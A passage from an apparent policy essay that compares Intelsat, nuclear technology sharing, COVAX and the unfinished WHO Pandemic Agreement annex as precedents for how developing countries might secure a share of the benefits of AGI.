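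This is an entitlement, a third option besides a seat and a gift. Companies would sign legally binding contracts in advance to supply the share during production, so recipients would not have to wait for rich countries to finish vaccinating their own people. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. Distribution would still have been far from equal, since about half the world's people lived in the 92 economies that COVAX supplied free.

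The entitlement does not yet exist in law. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, says countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement to bring it into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

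Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September round ended without consensus on several basic points, including which laboratories and databases would take part. Negotiators did not finish the text in the November round either. The new aim is adoption in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November. In early December 2026, a year and a half after the celebrations over the agreement, no manufacturer is obliged to supply doses under it.

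Much of the remaining dispute concerns how binding the promise should be. Developing countries want standard contracts that manufacturers must sign before they get pathogen samples or genetic data. In September, Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a substitute (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia, which speaks for a group of mostly developing countries, replied to European complaints about a "transactional approach" that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

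Cullinan reports that the European Union opposes such contracts. But Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds binding contracts in both the European and the African proposals, and describes a narrower disagreement over who must sign them and when. Under the African proposal, countries or regions would keep control of their pathogen data, and manufacturers would accept obligations before using it. The European proposal would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. European negotiators worry that obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and encourage scientists to find the data elsewhere.

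The African proposal is also a demand for control, because a country that holds the samples can refuse to share them if the benefits don't come. At the November round, Algeria warned on behalf of African countries that they would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also quotes Indonesia as saying that no country wants its response to the next pandemic to depend on "charity". These governments think they can rely on receiving benefits only if they can withhold something in return.

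Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that countries gain enough bargaining power from the pathogen data they supply. Manufacturers can often get a pathogen or its genetic sequence elsewhere, and it may be impossible to prove which sample led to which vaccine. Love proposes that governments enforce the obligation to share benefits when a company seeks approval to sell its product, a step no company can avoid. Pakistan answers the first objection by arguing that finding a sequence elsewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and with a clear record of its origin. Love's proposal seems easier to enforce, but it depends on the countries with the largest markets, most of which are rich.

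The United States, which has the most valuable market for medicines, also took no part in the final agreement, having announced that it was leaving the WHO. American companies made many of the most effective Covid-19 vaccines. Unless such companies choose to take part, or other governments require it as a condition of sale, the 20% will apply to a smaller total.

Votes helped developing countries to get this far. Each WHO member has one vote in the World Health Assembly, and Algeria speaks for about 50 African countries, so rich countries could not set the terms alone. Developing countries used their membership of the WHO to seek a legal right to benefits that companies outside it would provide. They might have got much less if they had negotiated as COVAX recipients.

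### Comparing the cases

| Case | Developing countries' say | Promised benefit | What arrived | What they asked to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Small weighted votes; newcomers capped at 17% together | Satellite service, technical data and a return on investment | Worldwide service by 1969 | Larger shares and a more international organisation |
| Intelsat after 1973 | One vote each in a mostly advisory Assembly; weighted votes on the Board | Service on equal terms, even for non-members | Service to about 175 countries and territories by the mid-1980s | Some built national or regional systems |
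| Nuclear energy | Equal votes in the IAEA; none among the founding suppliers | "Fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology | Medical and farming projects; restricted exports after 1974 | Dependable supply and assured funding |
| COVAX | Mostly advisory, from October 2020 | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | 910 million by then; nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 | Earlier involvement and binding shares |
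| Pandemic Agreement | Equal votes in the World Health Assembly | Rapid access to 20% of participating manufacturers' production | Nothing yet; the annex is unfinished | Contracts before access to pathogens |

In each case, developing countries kept asking for more after benefits had started to arrive, and their demands depended on whether supply had been reliable. Intelsat's service worked, and its newcomers asked for influence. Nuclear buyers and COVAX recipients had found supply unreliable and asked mainly for firmer guarantees. If this pattern holds, countries would still want a vote in a project that delivered benefits reliably, and would want contracts as well if it did not.

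Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially these three, which are well known because governments argued about them and left records. A benefit that everyone quietly accepted would leave fewer records. GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is an example. People all over the world use it free, and most governments have never asked for a vote on how the United States runs it. But China and India built their own systems, in India's case reportedly after the United States refused it data during a conflict with Pakistan in 1999. Adding GPS to the table would make benefits without votes look more acceptable for most countries, though not for the largest.

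The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a vote. Intelsat was negotiated during the Cold War, nuclear exports carried a risk of war, and COVAX operated in an emergency. Nearly all the evidence is about governments rather than the public. Few Nigerians, for example, probably had an opinion on Intelsat's voting rules in 1969. Diplomats also ask for more in most negotiations, whether or not their governments accept the organisation's authority.

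### Where AGI would differ

A provider could withdraw AGI much faster than any of these benefits. Nobody can take back an injected vaccine, and a reactor can run for months on the fuel already loaded. But a model on the project's servers could stop at once, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. A right to a fixed share of compute would therefore protect a country less than a right to a fixed share of vaccines, unless the computers and a copy of the model were in its territory.

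An AGI provider's lead might also last longer. Intelsat's customers gained other options as regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables spread, and India found French fuel for Tarapur when the Americans stopped supplying it. If AGI helped its owners build better systems, rivals might never catch up, and a country that lost access might find no comparable supplier. The country would also have less to bargain with. Intelsat needed foreign governments to allow earth stations on their land, and vaccine makers need samples from wherever a disease appears, but an AGI project might need very little from Malawi once it had trained its model.
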